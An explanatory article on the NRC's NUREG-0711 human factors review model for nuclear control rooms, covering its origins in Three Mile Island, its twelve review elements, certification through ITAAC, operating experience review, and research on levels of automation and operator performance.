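# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's human factors review model for nuclear control rooms (NUREG-0711)

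## What the review is and where it came from

NUREG-0711 is the guide that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, use to judge whether a reactor's designer has made it possible for operators to run the plant safely. It covers human factors engineering (HFE), which means designing equipment, procedures, training and jobs to fit what people can and cannot do. The company under review, called the applicant, is asking the NRC for a licence, certification of a reactor design or an amendment to an existing licence. The current version, Revision 3 of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, dates from November 2012. It divides the work into twelve elements, ranging from a study of earlier plants to checks on how operators perform once the new plant is working.

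### Three Mile Island

The review originated with the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. As designed, the turbine shut down, a relief valve opened to release the rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system, and the reactor shut down a few seconds later. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

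The operators had no direct indication of the valve's position. They had a light that showed whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, and when it went out, they assumed the valve was shut. They could have learned otherwise from the gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water, but those were on a panel behind the main control boards. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators had no way to sort the serious ones from the trivial, and the printer that logged them fell far behind. Emergency feedwater, the backup supply to the steam generators, was also not getting through because two valves were closed, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this.

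The operators made their worst mistake because no gauge showed the water level in the reactor vessel. They judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising even as the reactor lost water. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that the plant had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

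The operators were licensed and interpreted the information in front of them reasonably. Blaming or retraining them would not have changed the light, the hidden gauges or the alarms, which only a designer could change. The NRC likewise concludes from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other events that poor control-room design, procedures and training contribute significantly to accidents.

### From the regulation to the guide

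The legal basis is a set of requirements that the NRC adopted after the accident, in section 50.34(f) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.34(f)). Several of them seem to address problems at Unit 2. Applicants must provide indications of relief and safety valve position and of auxiliary feedwater flow, instruments for core cooling, and an automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed. They must also provide a console that displays the plant's most important safety readings together.

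The broadest requirement is 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(iii). An applicant must submit for Commission review "a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factor ..." before it commits to building the panels. This timing matters because a mistake is much cheaper to fix on a drawing than in steel and wiring. Under 10 CFR 52.47, the technically relevant parts of these requirements also apply to companies seeking certification of a standard design.

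The NRC uses "state of the art" to mean the principles that human factors practitioners accept at the time the applicant prepares the plan or product, which is a more conservative standard than the newest technology. A principle counts as accepted if it appears in a peer-reviewed standard or guidance document, or if research or industrial practice justifies it. The legal standard therefore changes as the field does, without the NRC having to rewrite the regulation.

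A regulation that short needs a good deal of interpretation, starting with Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for its own reviewers. The revised chapter, *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), lists what staff review: new control rooms, modifications to existing ones, changes to operator actions on which the safety analysis relies, and control rooms at plants that are closing down. It refers reviewers to two other documents for the criteria. NUREG-0711 has the criteria for the applicant's process of designing for people, and NUREG-0700 has the detailed guidelines for the displays, alarms and controls that result.

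### Why the NRC reviews the process

Until the 1990s, NRC staff assessed human factors by examining detailed plant designs. This became difficult under 10 CFR Part 52, a licensing route that lets a vendor obtain certification for a standard design that utilities can later build. The certification lasts 15 years, and in that time neither the NRC nor the designer can change it without new rulemaking. Control-room technology was changing much faster than that. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (1994), the first version of the guide, explains that the first applications for certification did not include detailed design information. Staff therefore had no finished control room to examine, but could review the applicant's method for producing one.

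In November 1991 the NRC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, to help develop the review criteria. John O'Hara of Brookhaven became the senior author. The team borrowed heavily from the US Department of Defense, which had been applying human factors to large systems for longer than industry had. Three applicants (General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Westinghouse) commented on the drafts.

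The missing drawings were one reason for the change. The other was that many human factors problems begin early in a project and are hardest to undo once the control room is finished. The NRC gave automation as an example. Designers had historically automated whatever the technology could do reliably, without much thought for how well a person could do the remaining job. They may have made that decision years before a reviewer had a screen to inspect.

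Reviewers would have reason to examine the design process even if every applicant submitted complete drawings, because they cannot observe plant safety directly. They have to infer it from the applicant's planning, analyses, design specifications and tests, each of which can mislead. The 1994 guide gives most weight to tests with operators working the complete system, but the pass criteria for those tests come from the earlier analyses. If the applicant's analysis of a task overlooks a reading that the operator needs, a check of the displays against that analysis will miss it too. So the reviewer wants to know how the applicant arrived at its criteria as well as whether the design met them.

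An applicant that has not finished an element can submit an implementation plan, which describes the method it will use, and NRC staff can base their safety finding on that plan. The risk is that the NRC certifies a design based on work the applicant has only promised to do. Revision 3 therefore requires the plan to be complete, detailed enough that different competent engineers following its steps would get consistent results, and verifiable, so that someone can later check the results against the criteria. The certification must also include "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria", which ensure that the applicant completes the element as planned. The applicant then reports the finished work in a results summary report. How well this process works depends on how detailed the plan is, because an applicant can easily follow a vague plan without proving much.

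### The twelve elements

The NRC arranges the elements in four groups.

| Group | Element | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | HFE programme management | The applicant has a qualified team with enough authority, and a plan for it to follow |
| | Operating experience review | The applicant has studied the human factors problems of predecessor designs, the earlier plants, systems or interfaces on which the new design builds |
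| | Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | The applicant has defined what the plant must do to stay safe, and has chosen a suitable level of automation for each function, from manual control to fully automatic |
| | Task analysis | The applicant has identified people's tasks and the alarms, information and controls that each task needs |
| | Staffing and qualifications | The applicant has analysed how many people the plant needs and what they must know |
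| | Treatment of important human actions | The applicant has found the operator actions that matter most for safety and has designed to limit errors in them |
| Design | Human-system interface design | The applicant has turned the task needs into a human-system interface (HSI): the alarms, displays, controls and aids through which operators see and act on the plant |
| | Procedure development | The procedures are accurate, explicit and easy to use |
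| | Training programme development | The applicant has built the training systematically, from the knowledge and skills that the jobs demand |
| Verification and validation | Human factors verification and validation | The interface supplies what the tasks need, follows the design guidelines and lets crews run the plant safely |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation | The plant as built matches the design that passed |
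| | Human performance monitoring | The test conclusions stay true as time passes and the plant changes |

Important human actions come from the conventional safety analyses, which often assume that an operator will do a certain thing, and from the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that estimates how often combinations of equipment failure and human error lead to an accident. Verification is checking on paper or at the panel. The last and largest test is integrated system validation (ISV), in which representative crews run scenarios on a simulator of the complete control room. Whenever a check reveals a mismatch between the design and a task need, a guideline or a performance criterion, the applicant records a human engineering discrepancy (HED), assesses how much it matters and corrects it if it is important.

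The NRC calls the approach "top-down" because the designer starts from the plant's goals and works down to the hardware. For example, one goal is to keep radioactive material away from the public, and one function that serves it is removing heat from the core after a shutdown. The designer might give that function to an automatic system that starts emergency feedwater, with an operator to confirm that it has worked and step in if it hasn't. Confirming this is a task, for which the operator needs a flow reading, valve positions and perhaps an alarm. The designer then groups tasks into jobs, assigns the jobs to staff positions and checks that nobody has too much to do. The last step is to build the flow reading and any alarm into a particular display, with a procedure and training to match.

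When the analysis follows this order, every instrument can be traced to a task that requires it. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island would have failed at the task stage because operators needed to know the valve's position and the light showed only the state of a circuit.

A review of a new plant will probably use all twelve elements, while a review of changes to a few displays in an old plant may need only some of them. Even for a new plant, other NRC staff do the detailed review of procedures and training under Chapter 13 of the Standard Review Plan.

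### Revisions

The 1994 version had ten elements and ended with verification and validation. In Revision 1, published in May 2002, the NRC added design implementation and human performance monitoring, which extended the review past the design stage and into plant operation. Revision 2 followed in 2004 with changes in response to public comments.

Revision 3 drew on several certification reviews of new plants. Its most important change was to broaden the "human reliability analysis" element and rename it "treatment of important human actions". Reviewers had concentrated on actions identified using the risk model, but other safety analyses in an application also relied on operators acting in time, so the new element covers both. The NRC also updated the material on automation and separated the criteria from the explanations around them, because users of the earlier version had found it hard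 to tell them apart.

O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012), in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3*, tentatively planned Revision 4 for 2013. It was to cover small modular reactors, the analysis of mental tasks such as diagnosis, and some basic questions about crew tests that were still open when Revision 3 was finished: how to obtain a representative sample of operators, how to set acceptance criteria, and how the performance measures relate to safety. No Revision 4 seems to have appeared by December 2026. The NRC last reviewed its web page for *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711, Revision 3)* in April 2025, and the 2012 text still appears to be the working version.

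The regulations above the guide may change before the guide does. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that a second package followed in September, covering existing plants as well as new applicants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) puts the final rules in February and March 2027. The July announcement does not mention human factors, so it does not indicate whether 50.34(f) will keep its present wording. Separately, since March 2026 applicants have been able to use 10 CFR Part 53, a new licensing framework open to any type of reactor.

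### In what sense the model is prescriptive

NUREG-0711 is not legally binding. Binding requirements exist only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders, and the guide's criteria use the word "should". For example, the applicant should identify its design assumptions and describe its team. An applicant may take a different approach, but under the Standard Review Plan it must identify where it departs from the acceptance criteria and show that its alternative is an acceptable way to meet the regulations. Following the guide is easier for most applicants because the staff have already said what they will accept.

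Some commitments that began as recommendations also become close to mandatory. If the NRC designates an implementation plan as "Tier 2*" in a design certification, the applicant needs the agency's approval before changing it.

The model mainly prescribes process and evidence. Applicants have to show which analyses they did, in what order, who did them and how the results were used in the design. They have much more freedom over the control room itself, so two applicants could satisfy the same criteria with control rooms that look very different. The exceptions are mostly specific features that Revision 3 takes from the regulations, such as the safety display console. The NRC intended from the start that reviewers could use the model on anything from a conventional room of gauges and switches to one run entirely from computer screens.

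## Setting up the programme and learning from earlier plants

The NRC judges an applicant largely on its design process, so the review starts with the people who carry it out. The first element, HFE programme management, covers who is on the human factors team, what the team has the power to stop and how it keeps track of problems. In the second element, the operating experience review, the team begins its technical work by finding out what went wrong and what went well at the plants the new design builds on.

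### The team and its authority

The NRC uses "HFE team" for whichever organisation has primary responsibility for the programme, so the applicant doesn't need a department of that name. If several organisations share responsibility, the applicant names one to lead. An appendix to the guide lists the expertise the team needs, including that of human factors specialists, nuclear and systems engineers, instrumentation engineers, procedure writers, trainers and people with experience of plant operations. Operating experience is useful because a former operator may notice problems that a display specialist might miss, such as a cluttered screen that nobody would have time to read in an emergency.

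The applicant must also show where the team sits in the company and to whom it reports. A team that reports to the manager responsible for delivering the control room on time would find it hard to delay it. When a product has a deficiency, the NRC wants the team to have authority to "control further processing, delivery, installation, or use" of the product until the deficiency is resolved. For example, the team could stop the company from installing display software that has a confusing valve symbol. The team must also check that designers have acted on its recommendations.

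The programme runs at least from the start of design to the end of the plant's first start-up tests. It covers the main control room, the remote shutdown facility, the two emergency support centres and the control stations around the plant, although the applicant can justify doing less for the support centres and control stations. Every subcontract that contributes to the programme must include human factors requirements, and the applicant must periodically check that the subcontractor meets them. At an operating plant, the team must also plan the changeover to new equipment, when the demands on staff can differ from those before or after it.

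The applicant must list its assumptions and constraints, which are decisions it made before doing any human factors analysis, such as the crew size or type of screen. A vendor that has already promised its customers a three-person crew will be tempted to conclude that three people are enough. A reviewer who knows the crew size was decided before the analysis can examine that analysis more closely.

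### Keeping track of problems

A reviewer can learn more from the team's record of problems than from its organisation chart, because the authority shown on a chart may never be used. The NRC requires a tracking system for issues that the applicant can't settle immediately. These include problems already known to the industry, those found during design and testing, and the human engineering discrepancies (HEDs) from later checks. The applicant can adapt an existing system, such as a plant's corrective-action programme.

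The applicant sets criteria for what goes into the tracking system and assigns people to log, track and resolve each issue and accept the outcome. An issue stays open until its potential to harm human performance has fallen to an acceptable level. The applicant has to justify any decision to do nothing, and a third party should be able to understand from the record how each issue ended. In the *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for the American version of a French-designed reactor, tracking continues into construction, and the last design check includes confirming that the applicant has addressed the discrepancies in its database.

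The system's weak point is that the applicant decides which issues to enter and what level of risk is acceptable. A short list could mean that the design is good or that the applicant set a high threshold for entering issues. NRC staff can audit the system at the applicant's offices, which is probably the best way to find out which explanation is right.

### Plans and results

Programme management produces only a plan. For the other elements, what the applicant submits depends mostly on timing. An applicant that has already finished the work can submit a results summary report without first submitting an implementation plan, but the report must describe the method as well as the findings. If the NRC has already approved an implementation plan, the report must contain enough detail to show that the results came from the approved method. In both cases, the report is a summary that cites fuller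 records, which NRC staff can inspect.

An implementation plan has to be complete, detailed and verifiable. Suppose an applicant writes in its plan for reviewing operating experience that "engineers will review relevant events at similar plants and consider them in the design". This plan isn't complete, because it doesn't identify the inputs, the analyses or the documents the work will produce. It isn't detailed, because two competent engineers could follow it and pick different events. It also isn't verifiable, because nobody could later check whether the engineers had considered the events. A better plan would name the databases and the years to search, give a rule for deciding which events are relevant, list the interview topics and specify how to record each finding and its resolution.

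The NRC doesn't ask for this much detail for every criterion. If a criterion only defines the scope of an analysis, the applicant can simply commit to meeting it.

### Certifying a design on a plan

When the NRC certifies a design based on a plan, the certification includes inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each ITAAC consists of a design commitment, a way of checking it and a criterion for passing. The licence holder or its contractors must complete the checks before loading fuel, and the Commission must find that the criteria are met before the plant can operate.

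The NRC's *Enrico Fermi Nuclear Plant Unit 3 Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria*, part of the licence for a reactor planned in Michigan, includes ITAAC 3.3.00.01 on operating experience. In slightly shortened form, it reads:

| Design commitment | Inspection | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The operating experience review follows its implementation plan | An inspection of the results summary report | A report exists that concludes that the review followed the plan. It contains the scope, the sources and a summary of the results, the risk-important human actions from predecessor plants and their resolutions, and the process for analysing, tracking and reviewing issues |

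Many ITAAC use the phrase "exists and concludes that". A draft attached to *Request for Additional Information No. 522 eRAI No. 9681 (14)* (Cranston, 2019), an NRC message to the small-reactor vendor NuScale, explains that the licensee meets the criterion when suitable documents exist and show that it has kept the commitment. These documents can be a single report or a collection of test reports, calculations and records.

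The Fermi ITAAC is also labelled "Design Acceptance Criteria", which the NRC uses when the design is unfinished at certification. Inspectors normally compare what the company built with what the NRC approved. For these criteria, the NRC's *Inspection of Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation ITAAC*, a 2014 procedure for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, instead has inspectors check that the final design came from the approved plans.

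Approving a method first lets the applicant hear the NRC's objections before it has spent money on the work, when it can still change its plans easily. It also avoids fixing the details of a control room many years before anyone builds it, which would leave operators with outdated screens.

The main objection is that a team can follow a sound method and still get a poor result. A report could contain everything on the Fermi list and still miss the most important event at the predecessor plant. NRC staff assess the results summary against the criteria in NUREG-0711, which should catch obvious gaps, but they have limited time. The AP1000 procedure allows 300 staff hours for the main inspection and 80 for closing the ITAAC. Inspectors also work from samples. For example, they check 30 of the 113 guidelines on presenting information. If a failure is found late, the applicant may already have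 ordered the equipment, and a small fix will look much more attractive than a redesign.

Some ITAAC are less vulnerable to this objection because they depend on how people perform. One model ITAAC from the NRC requires crews to complete an integrated system validation (ISV). The test report must conclude that they met the acceptance criteria for each scenario, either at the first attempt or after the applicant fixed the failures. A second ITAAC then requires the control room as built to match the validated design, including any changes resulting from the test.

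That makes it reasonably safe to approve work on the basis of a plan if a later test can show that the work was inadequate. Approving the operating experience review this way is harder to defend. A crew test covers only the scenarios that someone thought to include, and the review of past events is one of the main sources of those scenarios. If the team misses an event at this stage, no later step is certain to reveal it.

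### The operating experience review

One of the regulations that followed Three Mile Island, 10 CFR 50.34(f)(3)(i), requires applicants to have procedures for evaluating operating, design and construction experience and getting it to the designers in time to be useful. The human factors review covers part of that experience, starting with predecessor designs. A new reactor may have several predecessors, including some from outside the nuclear industry. The applicant has to explain how each predecessor relates to the new design, which problems the applicant found in the earlier design and how it has avoided them. It also has to identify the features that worked well, since a redesign can easily lose them.

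The next source is a list of problems that the industry already recognises, which Higgins and Nasta (1997) compiled for the NRC at Brookhaven in *Human Factors Engineering (HFE) Insights for Advanced Reactors Based Upon Operating Experience* (NUREG/CR-6400). Reactor designers had typically done broad reviews of experience, but Higgins and Nasta explain that the NRC wanted one that concentrated on human factors. The issues come from unresolved safety questions, Three Mile Island, NRC letters and notices, studies of operating experience, events during low power and shutdown, and reports of events at individual plants. The NRC also expects applicants to cover anything published in these categories since the list came out, so an applicant in 2026 has about thirty years of material to add.

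The applicant then looks at experience with the interface technology it plans to use. If the new control room will have computerised procedures or touch screens, the applicant needs to know what problems those have caused elsewhere, even if its predecessor plant had only paper and switches.

Interviews with operators can reveal problems that never became reportable events. At a minimum, the NRC wants them to cover normal operation, equipment faults, accidents, failed instruments, lost displays and shutting the reactor down from outside the control room. Interviewers also ask about the design itself, including alarms, controls, procedures, communication and staffing. An operator might explain that everyone on shift ignores a particular alarm because it goes off whenever a certain pump starts.

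Finally, the applicant identifies the important human actions at the predecessor plant and works out whether they still matter in the new design. For each one, it looks for occasions when operators had to perform the action and examines whether they succeeded and what helped them. If they made errors, the applicant identifies what needs to improve. If the new plant depends on different actions, the applicant has to state whether anyone has experience performing them.

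The findings then feed into most of the later elements:

| Later work | What the review of experience contributes |
|---|---|
| Function analysis and allocation | A starting point for requirements and for the division of work between people and machines, and reasons to change it |
| Task analysis, human reliability and staffing | Important actions and errors, troublesome tasks, and cases where there were too few staff |
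| Interface, procedures and training | Possible problems and solutions, and evidence for comparing design options |
| Verification and validation | Tasks to evaluate, events to turn into test scenarios, aspects of performance to measure, and issues to confirm as resolved |

### Events in digital control rooms, 2021 to 2025

A review limited to the 1997 list would miss most of the experience with digital control rooms. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines 59 events that Chinese nuclear plants formally reported between 2021 and 2025. Two analysts read each report and classified the event as a procedure problem, an interface problem, or an interface problem that led to or worsened a procedural one. They disagreed on eight events and settled those by discussion.

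The paper classifies 46 events (78%) as procedure-related and 22 (37%) as interface-related, with 19 in both groups. The abstract gives the interface-related share as 42.6%, but that is the paper's figure for its less serious category of events.

Of the 22 events with an interface problem, 19 (86%) were procedure-related, compared with 27 of the 37 without one (73%). The headline result is that interface involvement "more than doubles the likelihood of procedural deviation", but the likelihood rose by a factor of only about 1.2. It was the odds that more than doubled, from 27 to 10 without an interface problem to 19 to 3 with one, an odds ratio of 2.35. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.57 to 9.68 (p = 0.238), so the data are compatible with a large effect, no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

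Xiao and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict which events were procedure-related. It was right about 68% of the time, less often than the 78% they would have got by guessing "procedure-related" for every event. In a separate simulator experiment, six graduate students made 22 errors in 518 checks of plant readings. The researchers had deliberately built confusing names and layouts into the tasks, but they report no comparison run without them, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors those features caused.

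The sample is also limited to events serious enough to report, and it doesn't count the times operators used the same interfaces without trouble. Despite the paper's title, the event tables record a location for 56 events and place only 12 of them in the main control room. Seven of those 12 involved the interface. Other events in the sample concerned scaffolding, welds and pipework. The paper is therefore weak evidence about how much digital interfaces add to risk. But an applicant reviewing operating experience is mostly looking for specific mistakes to avoid, and the event descriptions contain several.

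### One finding, from event to closure

In one of the 2025 events, a procedure told an operator to confirm that an isolation valve was closed before draining a system. The display showed "O", which stood for "open". The operator was used to older indicators, where "O" typically meant closed, as in zero flow, according to Xiao and colleagues. The operator began draining the system and released water unintentionally. The plant corrected the display by replacing the symbol with the words OPEN and CLOSED.

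Suppose a US applicant designing a digital control room finds this report. An engineer on the HFE team logs it as an issue, with its source, and the team assigns it to the lead display designer. If the new displays already spell out valve positions, the designer can recommend no action and record why. If the draft design rules use "O" and "C", the designer changes the rules and corrects every display that follows them, while the procedure writers check that their steps use the same words as the displays. The task analysts confirm that the operator needs the valve's position before starting to drain.

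If a supplier has already finished software with the old symbols, the team can use its authority to hold back installation. The test planners might also write a scenario in which the valve is open when the crew expects it to be closed, and check whether the crew notices before draining. The team closes the issue once it has evidence that operators are unlikely to misread the display, and records what changed and how it checked. If a crew still gets the valve position wrong in the test, the applicant records an HED and must address it.

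### Designs without a close predecessor

All this is easier for a new version of an old reactor. According to Boring (2023), in *Human Factors for Advanced Reactors*, people run US plants much as they did when commercial nuclear power began, with several licensed operators working together in a main control room under a shift supervisor, supported by field workers. A designer who keeps that arrangement can draw on decades of experience, but less of it applies if a much smaller crew will run the plant from somewhere else, even if the pumps and valves are familiar.

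The review also applies to novel designs. The NRC expects even an innovative plant to include some systems and interfaces that resemble existing ones, and it wants the applicant to identify what each part of the design departs from. The applicant can look for a separate predecessor for each part. The cooling system might have one in an old test reactor, while the closest match for the control screens might be in a chemical plant. If no predecessor plant used a technology, the applicant has to look at other facilities that use it.

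Idaho National Laboratory describes the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II as a "best-case predecessor" for reactors cooled by liquid sodium. It operated in Idaho for three decades until 1994, providing experience of running a sodium-cooled plant. But it was a research facility with older controls, so its operators' experience may be little guide to how a small commercial crew would cope with modern automation.

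For some actions, the applicant will find no experience. It should then say so and enter the gap in the tracking system as an issue to resolve. The later analyses and simulator tests have to supply the missing evidence, and the applicant has good reason to start those tests early, while it can still change the design if operators struggle.

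## Dividing the work between people and automation

The third element of the review follows the applicant's study of earlier plants and covers two steps. In functional requirements analysis, the applicant identifies the functions the plant needs to protect the public and generate power. In function allocation, it assigns each function to people, automatic systems or a combination of the two.

### From a safety goal to a relief valve

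The applicant starts by breaking each goal into high-level functions, such as controlling the nuclear reaction or keeping enough water in the reactor's cooling system. It can often describe these functions without naming any equipment or deciding whether a person or a machine will act. It then breaks each function down into the processes that can achieve it, the systems that each process uses, and the components of those systems.

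The NRC illustrates this with one chain that starts from the goal of safety. One function that serves this goal is removing heat from the reactor. One way to do that is "feed and bleed", in which pumps push cool water into the reactor's cooling system while hot water and steam escape through a valve. This process depends on the pressure relief system, which includes a power-operated relief valve, the kind that stuck open at Three Mile Island. The valve has to open for feed and bleed but stay shut at other times to keep water in the cooling system, so an analyst who followed only one chain would miss one of these requirements.

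Heat normally leaves through the steam generators, with feed and bleed as a fallback. The applicant lists all such ways of performing each function and breaks each one down into specific requirements for equipment, software or human actions.

For each high-level function, the applicant also states the purpose and the signs by which someone could tell what state the function is in. Descriptions such as "high" or "falling" are enough at this stage. For heat removal by feed and bleed, the answers might be:

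| What the applicant states | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Carry heat away from the core so that the fuel doesn't overheat |
| Sign that the function is needed | The coolant is getting hotter and the steam generators have little water |
| Sign that it is available | The injection pumps have power and their tank has enough water |
| Sign that it is operating | Water is flowing in from the pumps and out through the relief valve |
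| Sign that it is achieving its purpose | The core temperature is falling |
| Sign that it can or should stop | The steam generators have water again and can remove the heat |

"Operating" and "achieving its purpose" need separate signs because a pump can run perfectly while its water leaks away before reaching the core. The last line, on when to stop, matters just as much, since the operators at Three Mile Island relied on the wrong sign, the pressuriser level, when stopping the emergency cooling. An applicant doing this analysis would have had to name a sign for stopping it but could still have chosen the pressuriser level, so the reviewer has to check that each sign is the right one.

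The applicant can do less analysis for functions that closely match those of a predecessor and caused no trouble there. The applicant must keep the analysis up to date until the plant is decommissioned, because engineers will need it whenever they consider a modification.

### Five levels of automation

The NRC describes five ways to share a function. The examples here all concern supplying water to the steam generators.

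| Level | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | A person does everything | An operator watches the water level and adjusts a valve |
| Shared operation | Automation does part of the function and a person does the rest | A controller adjusts the valve, while an operator starts and stops the pumps |
| Operation by consent | Automation takes control when a person tells it to, under close supervision | An operator orders the system to bring a second pump into service and watches it carry out the steps |
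| Operation by exception | Automation runs the function except in situations defined in advance | The system controls the pumps and valve, but hands over to an operator if its level sensors disagree |
| Fully automatic | Nobody needs to act | Emergency pumps start when the water level falls too low |

Full automation includes passive effects, such as water flowing downhill from a tank without a pump.

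These levels work best for a single, well-defined function. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation using nuclear simulators, found it much harder to rate a whole situation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe trying to score six simulator scenarios from a 1998 experiment by counting and timing the automatic devices and manual actions in each. They could justify almost any rating by changing the formula, and couldn't reproduce the ratings process experts had given. Their *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes a similar problem in aviation. Several airlines gave up a fixed scale of levels because pilots could switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. A reviewer therefore learns little from a label such as "shared" unless the applicant explains which parts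 the automation performs.

### Choosing a level

The applicant must give a technical basis for each allocation. The NRC accepts automation where a function needs a very fast response, constant repetition or very precise control, provided the technology is feasible and affordable. For example, if a pump stops and a response is needed within seconds, an operator is unlikely to notice and act in time.

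The NRC wants people to keep a function when it depends on human knowledge and judgement, when they need to stay involved to understand the situation well enough to act, or when they would otherwise be bored. Findings from the operating experience review can also justify an allocation.

The NRC's list of factors also includes cost, and the guide allows an applicant to rely on any one factor or a combination. Read literally, this would let an applicant automate a function simply to save money. But the applicant must also verify that the overall allocation uses human strengths and avoids human limitations, which gives a reviewer grounds to object.

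### The duties that remain

After a designer automates a function, operators still have to watch the automation, notice when it is failing and take over if necessary. The applicant has to consider these duties along with the functions that people perform themselves. It must also include them in its task analysis, because an operator can't take over from an automatic controller without suitable readings and controls.

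The applicant also has to describe the operators' role as a whole, since several reasonable decisions can add up to an impossible job. Suppose that in the first ten minutes after a shutdown, one operator has to spend four minutes confirming that emergency feedwater is working, four supervising an automatic pressure controller and five directing a field worker to a jammed valve. These duties take thirteen minutes in total, so unless the operator can safely do some of them at once, the applicant has to move a duty to someone else or change the level of automation. The applicant estimates task times properly in the next stage, but it can often spot such conflicts earlier.

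### The ironies of automation

The idea of dividing tasks according to the strengths of people and machines goes back to the American psychologist Paul Fitts and a 1951 report. His approach became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts's main remedies for human limitations were training, design and automation. The NRC's aim of using human strengths and avoiding human limitations is close to Fitts's idea.

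The main objection is that such a list treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They think designers should focus less on who does what and more on how to make people and machines "get along together."

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described many of these changes in process plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she explained that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever is too difficult to automate. The operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them.

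An operator who spends months watching an automatic controller loses the fine timing that manual control requires, yet has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator may also know little about what the plant has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a sudden failure allows no time for that.

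Bainbridge cites research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators who are made to log the readings can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a feedwater pipe leaks, for example, the controller may open the valve wider and keep the water level normal until the valve can open no further.

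The problem is worst when designers install a computer because it makes better decisions than people. An operator can't check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because the designer has already concluded that human judgement isn't good enough for the job.

She still thought a reliable automatic response was essential for failures that develop within seconds, and gave pressurised water reactors as an example. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't be built. For slower failures, she suggested that operators practise regularly, either on a simulator or by controlling the plant by hand briefly each shift. A very reliable system may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely get to practise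 on the plant itself.

### Experiments on levels of automation

Bainbridge relied mainly on examples and on earlier studies of skill and attention. Researchers have since compared levels of automation directly. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) trained 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory to run a simulated chemical plant. Only four had experience as process operators. All 16 had to keep four tank levels, one temperature and two chemical concentrations within range.

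On each of four days, every participant did a 20-minute run at each of four levels of automation. At the "intermediate" level, which the researchers equate with operation by consent, the system suggested actions and carried out those that the participant approved. At the "adaptable" level, participants chose which parts of the plant to automate. Each run was meant to include two routine changes in what customers wanted and two faults that needed human intervention. The table shows what happened in the minute after each event.

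| Level | Average seconds out of range after a routine change | Average seconds out of range after a fault | Average safety shutdowns after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Compared with manual control, full automation reduced the time out of range by 7.0 seconds after each routine change but added 10.9 seconds after each fault. If only the total time out of range mattered, automation would be better as long as routine changes outnumbered faults by more than about 1.6 to 1, and in a real plant the ratio would be far higher. But automation also roughly doubled the rate of safety shutdowns after a fault, so an applicant could report better average performance for a design that made rare failures more dangerous.

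The experiment was small, and Le Blanc and colleagues report these averages without significance tests. The experiment also gives little support to the usual explanation, that people using automation lose track of what is happening. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about recent events, participants scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 under full automation.

An earlier analysis of 18 experiments had found a similar trade-off, in which more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students.

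Tests with nuclear operators have given different results. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed an experiment in which licensed crews used a full nuclear simulator with four degrees of automation in their procedures. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, although the result was borderline (p = 0.05). The expected effects on workload and on handling failures didn't appear. However, the operators reported more difficulty staying involved when the procedures were more automated, which fits the lumberjack effect.

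Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation itself. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the automated procedures kept working and might well help a crew deal with it. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, when it should have covered their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. Their first objection matters most for the NRC's review, which examines whether operators can take over when the automation fails.

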